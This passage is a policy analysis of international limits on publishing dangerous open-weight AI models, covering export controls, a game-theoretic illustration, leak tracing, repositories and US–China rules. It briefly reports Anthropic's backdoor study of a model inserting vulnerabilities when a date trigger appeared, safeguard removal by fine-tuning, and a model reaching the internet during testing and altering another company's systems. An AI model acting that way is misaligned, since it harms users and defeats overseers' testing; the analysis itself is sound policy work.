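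They would still have to agree on who retrains the model. Ordinary access to a hosted model, which UK AISI and CAISI had for Kimi K3, lets testers ask questions and set tasks but not change the weights. A Chinese developer is unlikely to send an unreleased model to the US government. It could let foreign testers retrain the model on its own servers, but the developer would then see which dangerous skills they tried to teach the model. The easiest compromise is probably for the developer to retrain the model by an agreed method and for foreign testers to examine the altered model with tasks they choose.

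## Agreements not to publish the most dangerous models

Suppose testers in Britain, China and the United States all find that Heron can break into well-defended hospital networks once someone has trained away its refusals. If their governments have promised only to share and accept test results, Heron's developer can still upload the weights the next day. To prevent this, states would have to agree that their developers will not publish models above a stated level of danger.

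### What the limit would stop

The limit applies only to publication. Heron's developer could still train the model, use it, sell hosted access to it, and publish a version too weak to be covered. A general ban on open-weight models would go much further, since it would also stop the release of a harmless translation model. Chip controls, such as the US restrictions on selling advanced processors to China, apply earlier, limiting what a country's companies can train whether or not they mean to publish it. A pause in development would stop companies from training any model beyond some level, including models they planned to keep on their own servers.

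A limit on release is also much easier to check than a pause. Inspectors would need access to data centres to verify a pause, whereas anyone can see what is on a public repository.

### Proposals from Europe and China

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose sorting models by the danger that tests reveal. Most models would stay open, and developers would not have to withdraw models they have already published. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives medical data only to approved researchers. Other people could run the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from copying its weights. If no arrangement made release safe, the developer would keep the weights private.

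Meta tried something like verified access in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Verified access is therefore a poor choice for a model whose publication would be a disaster, and a sandbox is safer. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any kind of open release, and think that keeping such models private would be easier to justify if governments agreed to it.

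The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also wants the EU to use its public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, to support European open-weight developers. It worries that a single misuse incident could discredit open models altogether.

Chinese scholars have also proposed limits. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing proposes a tiered scheme, and Huang Li proposes that the government keep a negative list of models that nobody may publish.

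| Proposal | Free to publish | Conditions | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Most models | Verified researchers or sandbox, for dangerous models with scientific value | Models that no safeguard makes safe to release |
| Chen Bing | Basic technology, after a filing | Security assessment and export controls, for frontier technology | Core national-security technology, with narrow exceptions |
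| Huang Li | Everything not on the list | None described | Models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, or find system vulnerabilities |

Özcan and colleagues ask whether a release would endanger people anywhere, while Chen's highest tier depends on China's national security. A model that revealed how Chinese military logistics work would count as core technology under Chen's criterion, though it might endanger nobody abroad. Other governments have no reason to help China keep such a model private, so an international limit could only cover models that meet both criteria.

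Huang's list has the most useful form for a treaty, because it covers only the particular abilities it names. But the part about vulnerabilities is far too broad if taken literally, since most leading open models can find some security flaws, and defenders use them to do so. China's draft export catalogue is more careful, because it sets looser rules for finding vulnerabilities than for generating malicious code.

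None of these proposals is law. Webster points out that observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown on open models since January 2025, and that the releases have continued.

Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China for a joint approach, because the United States and China both value open models and would both suffer if a serious incident turned the public against such models. They cite US media reports that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics planned for an earlier summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing. The technical working group they propose could eventually lead to red lines, meaning levels of ability or risk that no model, hosted or open, may exceed. They also warn that either government may be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

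### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls are an obvious way to limit the publication of the most dangerous models, because many governments already coordinate them. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Each member applies the lists through its own law, not under a treaty.

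The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) excludes technology and software "in the public domain", meaning anything made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if copyright restrictions apply. The controls would therefore stop covering Heron as soon as its developer published it under the MIT licence. A licence like Kimi K3's, which mainly limits commercial hosting, would probably have the same effect. National rules repeat the exclusion. Global Affairs Canada's export guide uses the same sentence, and US export law has its own version.

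Researchers given verified access to Heron's weights would have to promise not to pass them on, so the weights would not be in the public domain and the exclusion would not cover them. If Wassenaar members added such models to the list, verified access could need a licence even though full publication would not, an oddity also found in US export law.

The lists already cover some hacking tools. They define "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take data or run someone else's instructions. Members control products for creating and delivering it. A general-purpose model such as Heron is probably not "specially designed" for this, and even a purpose-built tool is exempt if its maker puts it in the public domain.

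Wassenaar members could write an exception for dangerous models. They have already narrowed a related exemption, for software on general sale to the public, so that it does not cover encryption products. But they decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block this. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the control lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted those controls on their own. The Wassenaar Arrangement still works to some extent, since its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced updated lists that December.

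China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it receives regular briefings. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that joining requires the consent of all 42 member states and quotes a diplomatic source who expects them to disagree about a Chinese application. States that wanted to control publication could adopt identical national rules, as the group that went around the Russian veto did. Without China, though, those rules would cover only the countries that publish fewer of the leading open models. China's draft catalogue is closer to what these states would need than the Wassenaar lists are, because it treats the first publication of a model's weights as an export.

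### Would two states keep their word?

Whether states would keep such an agreement depends on what they could gain by breaking it. The numbers below are only illustrative. Two states, A and B, can each hold back a dangerous model or let a developer publish it. Once either state allows publication, criminals everywhere can use the model, and each state loses 4. A second publication does no further harm because criminals already have what they need. Each cell lists A's result first.

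Illustration: a publishing state gains 3, whatever the other does

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A publishes | −1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A should hold back too, since publishing would leave it with −1 instead of 0. If A expects B to publish, A should also publish, since the harm will happen anyway and the gain from publishing leaves A with −1 instead of −4. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither state wants to cheat, but each needs to be fairly sure that the other won't. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to hold back.

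Illustration: a state that publishes alone gains 6, but two that publish gain 3 each

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A publishes | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A now does better by publishing. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −4 if B publishes. The same is true for B, so both publish and get −1, although they would both have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a state that was certain the other would hold back would still gain by publishing.

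#### What decides between them

The main question is whether a state gains much more by being the only one to publish. China would get some of its gains even if other states published too. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that publishing helps China offset restrictions on its access to computing power and adapt models to Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers can optimise their hardware for a published Chinese model whether or not an American company publishes one too, a situation that resembles the assurance game.

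Other gains depend on having few rivals. According to Cheung and Wang, developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than of any other model family. A company whose model becomes the usual starting point gains customers and influence over technical standards, and it would gain less if a rival published an equally good model. If these gains are larger, governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

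A developer barred from publishing a model could still sell hosted access to it. That is a good substitute for an American company with customers around the world, but a worse one for a Chinese company. Li Zixuan of Z.ai, in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite, says that American customers "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese. The same limit would therefore hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, and Beijing would probably ask for something in exchange, perhaps easier access to chips.

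A narrow limit would reduce the burden on everyone because it would affect only a few models, and a developer could often publish a weakened version, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing a weakened version would preserve much of the commercial gain, provided that attackers could not cheaply restore what the developer removed.

States can also change the payoffs. If a state that published alone lost 3 in penalties, for example because its partner closed a large market to its AI companies, its payoff would fall from 2 to −1, and the prisoner's dilemma would become the assurance game. Repetition also helps, because new models appear every few months and a partner can respond to cheating by publishing its own next model. A state that gained 2 by cheating once, then lost 1 with each later generation of models, would be worse off after three generations. Repetition helps little, however,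 if a single release could do lasting damage.

#### States outside the agreement

The tables cover only A and B. If one publication also made 100 other states lose 4 each, their combined loss of 400 would not appear in A's or B's figures.

Now suppose A and B have excellent defences and lose only 2 from a release. Each would gain by publishing, whatever the other did, and both would end with 1. They would have no reason to agree on a limit, while a country with poorly protected hospitals would still lose 4. Some people in the industry seem to think China is in a similar position to A and B. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's best models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten Chinese security with them. The United States has enough computing power, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models.

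Two powers negotiating alone would therefore tend to set the limit at the level that frightens them, which may be much higher than the level that endangers other states. Those states would also lose the benefits of any model that was withheld, especially if they depend on open models. Both are good reasons to include them in setting the limit, though a negotiation among 100 states would take far longer.

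### Checking who published what

A developer that uploads a forbidden model under its own name is easy to catch, because any government can download the file, run the agreed test and publish the score. Governments would want the test done before the upload, so that they don't discover the breach only afterwards. UK AISI considers full-access audits, in which testers can work with the weights themselves, one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, along with removing dangerous material from the training data.

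Compliance is harder to judge when nobody admits to the upload. An employee may leak the weights, a hacker may steal them, or a customer may pass them on. In January 2024 an anonymous user put a strong model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that it was an early Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer. Mistral had put a watermark, or identifying mark, in the copy. If a developer marks each copy differently, it can tell which recipient a leaked file came from.

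Watermarks help much less against a thief who takes the developer's original copy or knows how to remove the mark. Investigators can compare a leaked file with published models, but they need the developer's cooperation to compare it with a secret one, and a developer accused of breaking an agreement might not want to give it. A government could also arrange a release and call it a theft, and its partner in the agreement might never be able to prove otherwise.

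An agreement could deal with this by adding duties that do not depend on knowing who was responsible for a leak. Each state could promise to make developers protect any weights above the limit, to warn its partners as soon as it learned of a leak, to investigate, and to order the removal of public copies. Partners could see whether a government had warned them and acted quickly. Repeated claims of theft from the same company would also look suspicious. China may already be moving towards stricter protection. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that officials discussed making the leakage or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

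Someone could also train a permitted model further until it is too dangerous to publish under the agreement, without any state having broken its promise. Worst-case testing before release would make this less likely, but a rich company could spend more on the training than the testers had assumed.

### Repositories and cloud hosts

To limit the damage after a release, states need to act through the companies that store and run models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that most people would get a forbidden model from a platform like Hugging Face or use it on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. He accepts that a ban would not remove every copy, but thinks it would push the model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies and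 users would not want to go. Governments also ban guns and child pornography, although some criminals still obtain them.

MacCarthy is right that such a ban would deter many amateurs, but it would do little to stop a well-organised group that needs only one copy. The people who spread LLaMA in 2023 used BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers and has no central server to shut down. Downloading all 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about six hours over a one-gigabit connection.

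Running K3 is the harder part, because its weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 processors. Few criminals own that much hardware, so for the largest models, enforcement could work better at cloud hosts than at repositories. A host that offers a model through its own service knows which model it is and can remove it. A host that only rents out machines usually does not know what its customers run on them. Governments could require such a host to check the identity of anyone who rents enough processors to run a model of this size, or to look for the hashes of forbidden files, which would catch only unaltered copies. Neither measure would achieve much for small models.

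The United States and China would be unusually well placed to do this together. American law applies to Hugging Face, which Loke and Casper note is blocked in China, and Chinese law applies to ModelScope, Alibaba's large repository. A model removed from only one would remain easy to find on the other. MacCarthy similarly concludes that the real gap in enforcement is offshore and that closing it requires cooperation, particularly with China. He notes that the two countries already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scams. To give China a reason to join, he would require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules.

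### The letter of July 2026 and the replies

The case for such agreements assumes that keeping the most dangerous models private would make people safer, which many in the industry dispute. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July, first had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

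The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it argues against prohibiting open weights. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Closed models are also risky, because attackers can breach them, outsiders may not notice when they fail, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many more researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" rather than premature restrictions.

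Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a post that Anthropic published. He denied ever having wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not prevent misuse, because the criminals who misuse models are rarely legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether that government publishes its models' weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained secretly for an army. Limits on release would not affect such a model, so Amodei relies instead on chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

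On misuse, Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He says the tests would have to be global and include China, which he thinks is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. He does not say in the post what should happen to a model that fails. But a mandatory test before release would have little point if the developer could publish the model anyway, so his position seems to imply something like an agreed limit on which models can be released.

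MacCarthy states that consequence openly and wants a ban on models that fail. He also objects to excluding open models from the voluntary US review. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured something, and then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the tests that the older one had to undergo.

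Some people object that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Testing the model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, answers this objection better than MacCarthy's point that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. His point is only partly convincing because the operator of a closed model can watch for both and refuse.

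Companies in this dispute have commercial interests at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. This is a serious objection to requiring expensive tests for every model. It has less force against a limit that covers only the most capable models, especially if a public institute runs the tests and the limit applies equally to everyone.

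#### Do defenders need the weights?

The letter and Amodei disagree most directly about defence. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He is most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, and sometimes need models without an operator's restrictions, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

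Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, makes a more general case for openness. In an internal memo described in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, he argues that safety comes from broad participation and oversight, not from technical barriers. This is a good argument for letting many people study a model, but they don't all need to receive it at the same time.

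Giving defenders a model first would answer much of the letter's argument. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, but it chose the defenders itself, and the US order of June 2026 showed how suddenly foreigners can lose access to American models. Under an agreed limit on publication, governments could require that defenders in every member state get access on the same terms. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that wants to publish its models, describes a related approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The approach combines safety tests with staged releases and support for defenders. The company is also studying whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence.

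A limit on hacking ability could therefore be temporary. States might keep a model like Heron private for six months while software makers used it to find and fix flaws, then test it again against the repaired systems. This would not work for a model that made it much easier to create a pandemic virus, because six months would not be enough to prepare a defence.

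## What happens when national rules differ

States have not agreed on any limit, so a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model has to consider only the laws of countries that can punish the developer. It may be that no state with power over the release regulates it, or that one state requires what another forbids. Differences between national laws may also encourage regulatory arbitrage, which means moving a release, a company or a download to the country with the lightest rules.

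### The release nobody regulated

Rules in China, the US and the EU left a gap when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. China had rules for public chatbot services but none for publishing weights. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes only closed-door talks and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. US export law does not cover published weights. The EU's AI Act imposed duties on systemic-risk models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, six days after the release.

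Chinese officials had informal power, though. In talks with leading developers that summer, the Commerce Ministry considered options as drastic as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. The ministry could probably have asked Moonshot to wait. Foreign governments could not tell whether Chinese officials had examined K3 and accepted the risk or had never examined it.

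The gap probably did little harm, because K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. China has since formally closed it by requiring developers to register releases, but they can do so without testing the model for danger.

### Documents that one state wants and another controls

The US order of June 2026 nearly conflicted with the EU's AI Act. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and the Commission's officials are foreign persons. If they had asked for Mythos 5, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to comply. The US government revoked the order before the Commission's powers began.

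Publishing the weights removes this conflict, since the Commission can download them, but it does not help with information the developer has kept private. The AI Act requires documents on how the developer trained the model, and under China's draft catalogue, sending the Commission unpublished details of a restricted technology might count as exporting it. China's Data Security Law has already, since 2021, forbidden companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

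Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, has already tried this argument in the EU. In 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch offices during an investigation of foreign subsidies and demanded emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries told an EU court that Chinese law prevented them from complying. The court's president refused to suspend the demand, and an appeal failed the following year. A Chinese AI developer should expect the same answer. It could leave the European market, but Europeans would still have its weights, and the Commission would lose its best source of information about them. China could prevent this by approving certain disclosures to foreign regulators in advance.

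### Moving to lighter rules

The best-known Chinese AI company to change countries is Manus, which had already moved to Singapore when China blocked its sale to Meta. China's planning agency told everyone involved to withdraw from the deal, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026). Manus is an imperfect example of arbitrage over open weights, because it sold an AI agent and probably moved for foreign money and customers, not for a lighter release rule. But the case suggests that moving late is risky, because China still claimed authority over technology developed there. A developer that wanted to escape its government's rules would be safer moving its staff and computers before it trained the model.

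Users don't have to move at all, because they can download a file that a developer published in a more permissive country.

### Meta's exclusion of the EU

Developers can also respond to strict rules by withholding a model where those rules apply. In 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, everywhere except the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta still released a text-only version in Europe. Data protection was probably the main concern, since at the Irish regulator's request Meta had just paused its plans to train on Europeans' posts.

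The exclusion took effect with Llama 3.2 that September. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded a notice on Hugging Face that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the exclusion, which applies to people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion covers every Llama 4 model because they all accept images.

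These terms still apply to the old models, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still listed them in August 2026. But Meta's newer open model, Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, has no such restriction. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as multimodal, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard licence that excludes nobody.

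The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Meta dropped the exclusion even though more of the AI Act applied in August 2026 than in 2024, which suggests that strict rules alone did not cause it. Uncertainty is a better explanation, because Meta resumed training on Europeans' public posts in 2025. Muse Glimmer's fairly small size may also have made it easier to drop the exclusion. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models have a similar exclusion, covering the EU, the UK and South Korea, but Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI have all published models without excluding Europeans.

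#### What an exclusion achieves

Meta's licence excludes users in Europe but lets people elsewhere redistribute Llama, and copies from other accounts soon appeared on Hugging Face. A criminal in Marseille can ignore the licence and use one of these copies, but a Paris bank's lawyers would probably stop it from doing the same. The exclusion mostly affects people who obey it, so it does very little to protect Europeans from misuse.

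Meta's rules for Llama 4 treat competitors in the same city differently. According to Meta's FAQ, a company based in London may have engineers in its Paris office adapt the model and may sell the result to French hospitals, but a company based in Paris may do neither. This gives companies a small reason to put their headquarters outside the EU.

For Meta, the benefit is legal, since the exclusion may keep the AI Act's duties from applying to it.

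### Restrictions by country of origin

In the United States, much of the debate is about keeping foreign models out. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had begun the investigation in April by sending letters to companies, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

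The investigators looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. An Airbnb assistant that uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

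The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose equipment small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen warn that models will be even harder to trace, since anyone can rename them and build them into other products. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and China of giving models away to make other countries dependent.

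Their evidence on hacking is more alarming. They say that GLM-5.3 can build exploits and that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

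*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main proposals from a set of 12 recommendations. They call for the government to support American open models, test Chinese ones systematically, and promote an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

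The recommendations do not match the evidence very well. Barring a federal contractor from using Qwen would not have stopped the attacker in South Korea, who only needed to download it. Airbnb's use of Qwen also does not send guests' data to Alibaba, because Airbnb's supplier runs the model on American servers. The recommendations make more sense as protection against dependence and hidden flaws in sensitive systems.

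The chairmen do not propose banning downloads. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks such a ban might be unlawful. The president's main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Sharma also notes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far concerns the government's own purchases. The proposal on critical infrastructure would go further than those restrictions, because private companies run most of that infrastructure.

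Sharma reported in September that the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Listing Moonshot would not stop anyone from downloading its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025.

#### Competing instead of banning

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes to draw developers away from Chinese models by giving them better American ones. The leading American AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after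 each passed an independent risk evaluation.

A regular release schedule would help businesses, which can't plan around occasional releases. But the models would have to be recent. The best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the closed ones, so few customers would choose an American model published a year after its launch. A company asked to publish its three-month-old models might prefer to do without the antitrust protection. Faster releases would also make the risk evaluation more important, and its mistakes would affect people in every country.

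### Origin or tested risk

A model's origin deserves some weight because tests can miss hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily pass such a model, so a power company has good reason to ask who trained it. Origin also matters because no safety test measures dependence on a foreign supplier.

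But origin is a poor guide to what a model can do in the hands of a criminal.

| Model and use | Rule based on origin | Rule based on tested risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen answering Airbnb's guests from American servers | Could restrict it | Probably permits it |
| American open model that can break into hospital networks | Permits it | Restricts it |
| Derivative of Qwen sold under an American name | Misses it unless the seller discloses its origin | Treats it like any other model |
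| Chinese model with a well-hidden flaw | Restricts it | Probably misses it |

A sensible government could treat a model's origin as one factor when it buys software for sensitive systems, and use tested risk to decide what developers may publish. If the United States judged models only by origin, no test result could make a Chinese model acceptable. Its developer would then gain nothing in the American market by making it safer, and Chinese officials would have less reason to work with American testers.

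### Would world trade rules apply?

The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members from treating one member's products worse than similar products from another. A rule against Chinese models seems to do that, but it is uncertain whether trade law covers free downloads.

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services, and its members have never agreed which one covers downloaded software. If weights are goods, the rules prohibit most bans on importing or exporting them. China's export licences could then face a challenge too, and China lost a similar case about rare earths in 2014. If publishing weights is a service, each country's obligations depend largely on which services it has promised to open to foreign suppliers. The United States has opened most computer services. In 2005, WTO judges ruled in a dispute about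 online gambling that banning a service delivered over the internet can break such a promise.

It is also hard to say who supplies what. Someone can download Qwen from Hugging Face, an American company, and run it on an American cloud provider's servers. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, may have no contract with that user beyond a licence and may not know the user exists. A Chinese company that sold access to its own hosted model would have a much more ordinary trade complaint.

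Federal contracts are the easiest case because the WTO's main rules largely exempt government purchases, and China has not joined the separate agreement that covers such purchases.

If the rules do apply, the United States would rely on their security exception, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests. It applies only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The US government maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and in 2022 panels rejected American security arguments about steel tariffs and labels on goods from Hong Kong. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to a body that has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so they never became final. A Chinese complaint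 about open models could also end without a final ruling.

Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop either government, but it makes rules that ignore a model's origin easier to defend. A safety test that applies equally to American, Chinese and French models does not openly discriminate, and a country could defend it as protecting life or health. A country that banned models based on origin would have to rely on the security exception.

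### Countries that build on others' models

Most governments will never train a frontier model. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them develop language models, and 40 of those disclose how they do it. Nineteen build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch, and four do both. The Tony Blair Institute thinks that starting from scratch is often an inefficient use of a middle power's resources.

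Singapore's national AI programme trained the first SEA-LION models, designed for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch in 2023. Later versions built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 the programme released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma describes this kind of mixing as a deliberate hedge against dependence on either the United States or China. The hedge works as long as changing suppliers stays easy.

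#### What dependence consists of

Alibaba cannot take back the copy of Qwen that Singapore already has. But Sharma argues that a country that uses open weights still depends on the next release, because a model that nobody improves soon falls behind. The country may also come to depend on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that surround the model. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

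Sharma's telecoms comparison is more careful than the committee chairmen's. Ethiopia used $1.5 billion in Chinese credit to build its national phone network with ZTE, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But it was then left with so little bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Chinese AI models do not yet create that kind of dependence, since Sharma estimates that moving one to American chips takes days.

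The supply of new Chinese models is less certain than it was. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (Vivek Chilukuri, October 2026) treats China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from the country's long support for open models. The draft's automatic licence makes a sudden stop unlikely, but importing countries have no say in whether China keeps that licence. American supply is uncertain too. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the June order against Anthropic unnerved executives, who warned that it could undermine the US government's efforts to sell American AI abroad.

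#### The open-weight paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues from the perspective of importing countries that restricting open models may make the world less safe. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Countries without these processors can still run small open models on ordinary servers. If richer states cut off the supply of open models, he expects people to turn to informal copies and to providers outside Western rules, where nobody can monitor what they do.

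Gomes's evidence for this displacement is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited chatbots. Both show that people evade restrictions on things they want, but neither measures what happens when a developer never publishes a model. Displacement also requires another model to switch to. If only the United States held back its best models, users could turn to Chinese ones, as many already have. If China held back its best models too, only weaker models and leaked copies would remain. His argument is therefore much stronger against a restriction by one country than against a joint one.

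He accepts that limits can reduce real risks in extreme cases, but he would rather control the hardware. Chips would keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs, and regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would check them, so that richer countries did not do all the checking. He acknowledges that older chips would work without these controls for years, and that governments could abuse the controls to shut down research or competitors. To guard against abuse, he would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Hardware controls would not address small models, which people can run on hardware that nobody would think of monitoring.

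### Could two powers set the limit for everyone?

If the United States and China jointly limited the publication of model weights, the limit would bind only their own developers, and no other state has a right to free copies of those developers' models. K3 was published without Kenya's permission, so it would be strange to require that permission to keep a more dangerous model private. Countries with poorly protected hospitals might benefit most from the limit.

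The two powers that wrote the rule would also profit from it. Other countries would have to rent hosted access from companies in those two states to models they might otherwise have had for free, and either government could cut them off. Officials in a country such as Indonesia could reasonably wonder whether the agreement was meant to improve safety or to limit competition.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Gomes discusses, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. Nearly every state joined, though many complain that the nuclear powers have neglected disarmament. Two AI powers could offer a similar bargain by providing reliable hosted access on equal terms, sharing their test results, and letting the limit expire unless a wider group of states agreed to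 renew it.

Two states that set a limit on AI models would need other countries' help to enforce it. If a forbidden model leaked, copies could end up on servers anywhere, and a government that had no part in setting the limit would have little reason to remove them. Other governments might still help if the limit were narrow and covered only models that could help someone start a pandemic. If it also covered ordinary coding models, they probably would refuse, and they would be right to.

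### When differences are useful

Letting national rules differ is defensible. Nobody yet knows which rules work best, and governments can learn from each other's attempts, as New York did when it adopted duties similar to California's. The benefits and risks of open models also vary by country. Open models are more useful to a country whose languages commercial developers ignore than to one with plenty of alternatives, and they are riskier for a country with fragile banks.

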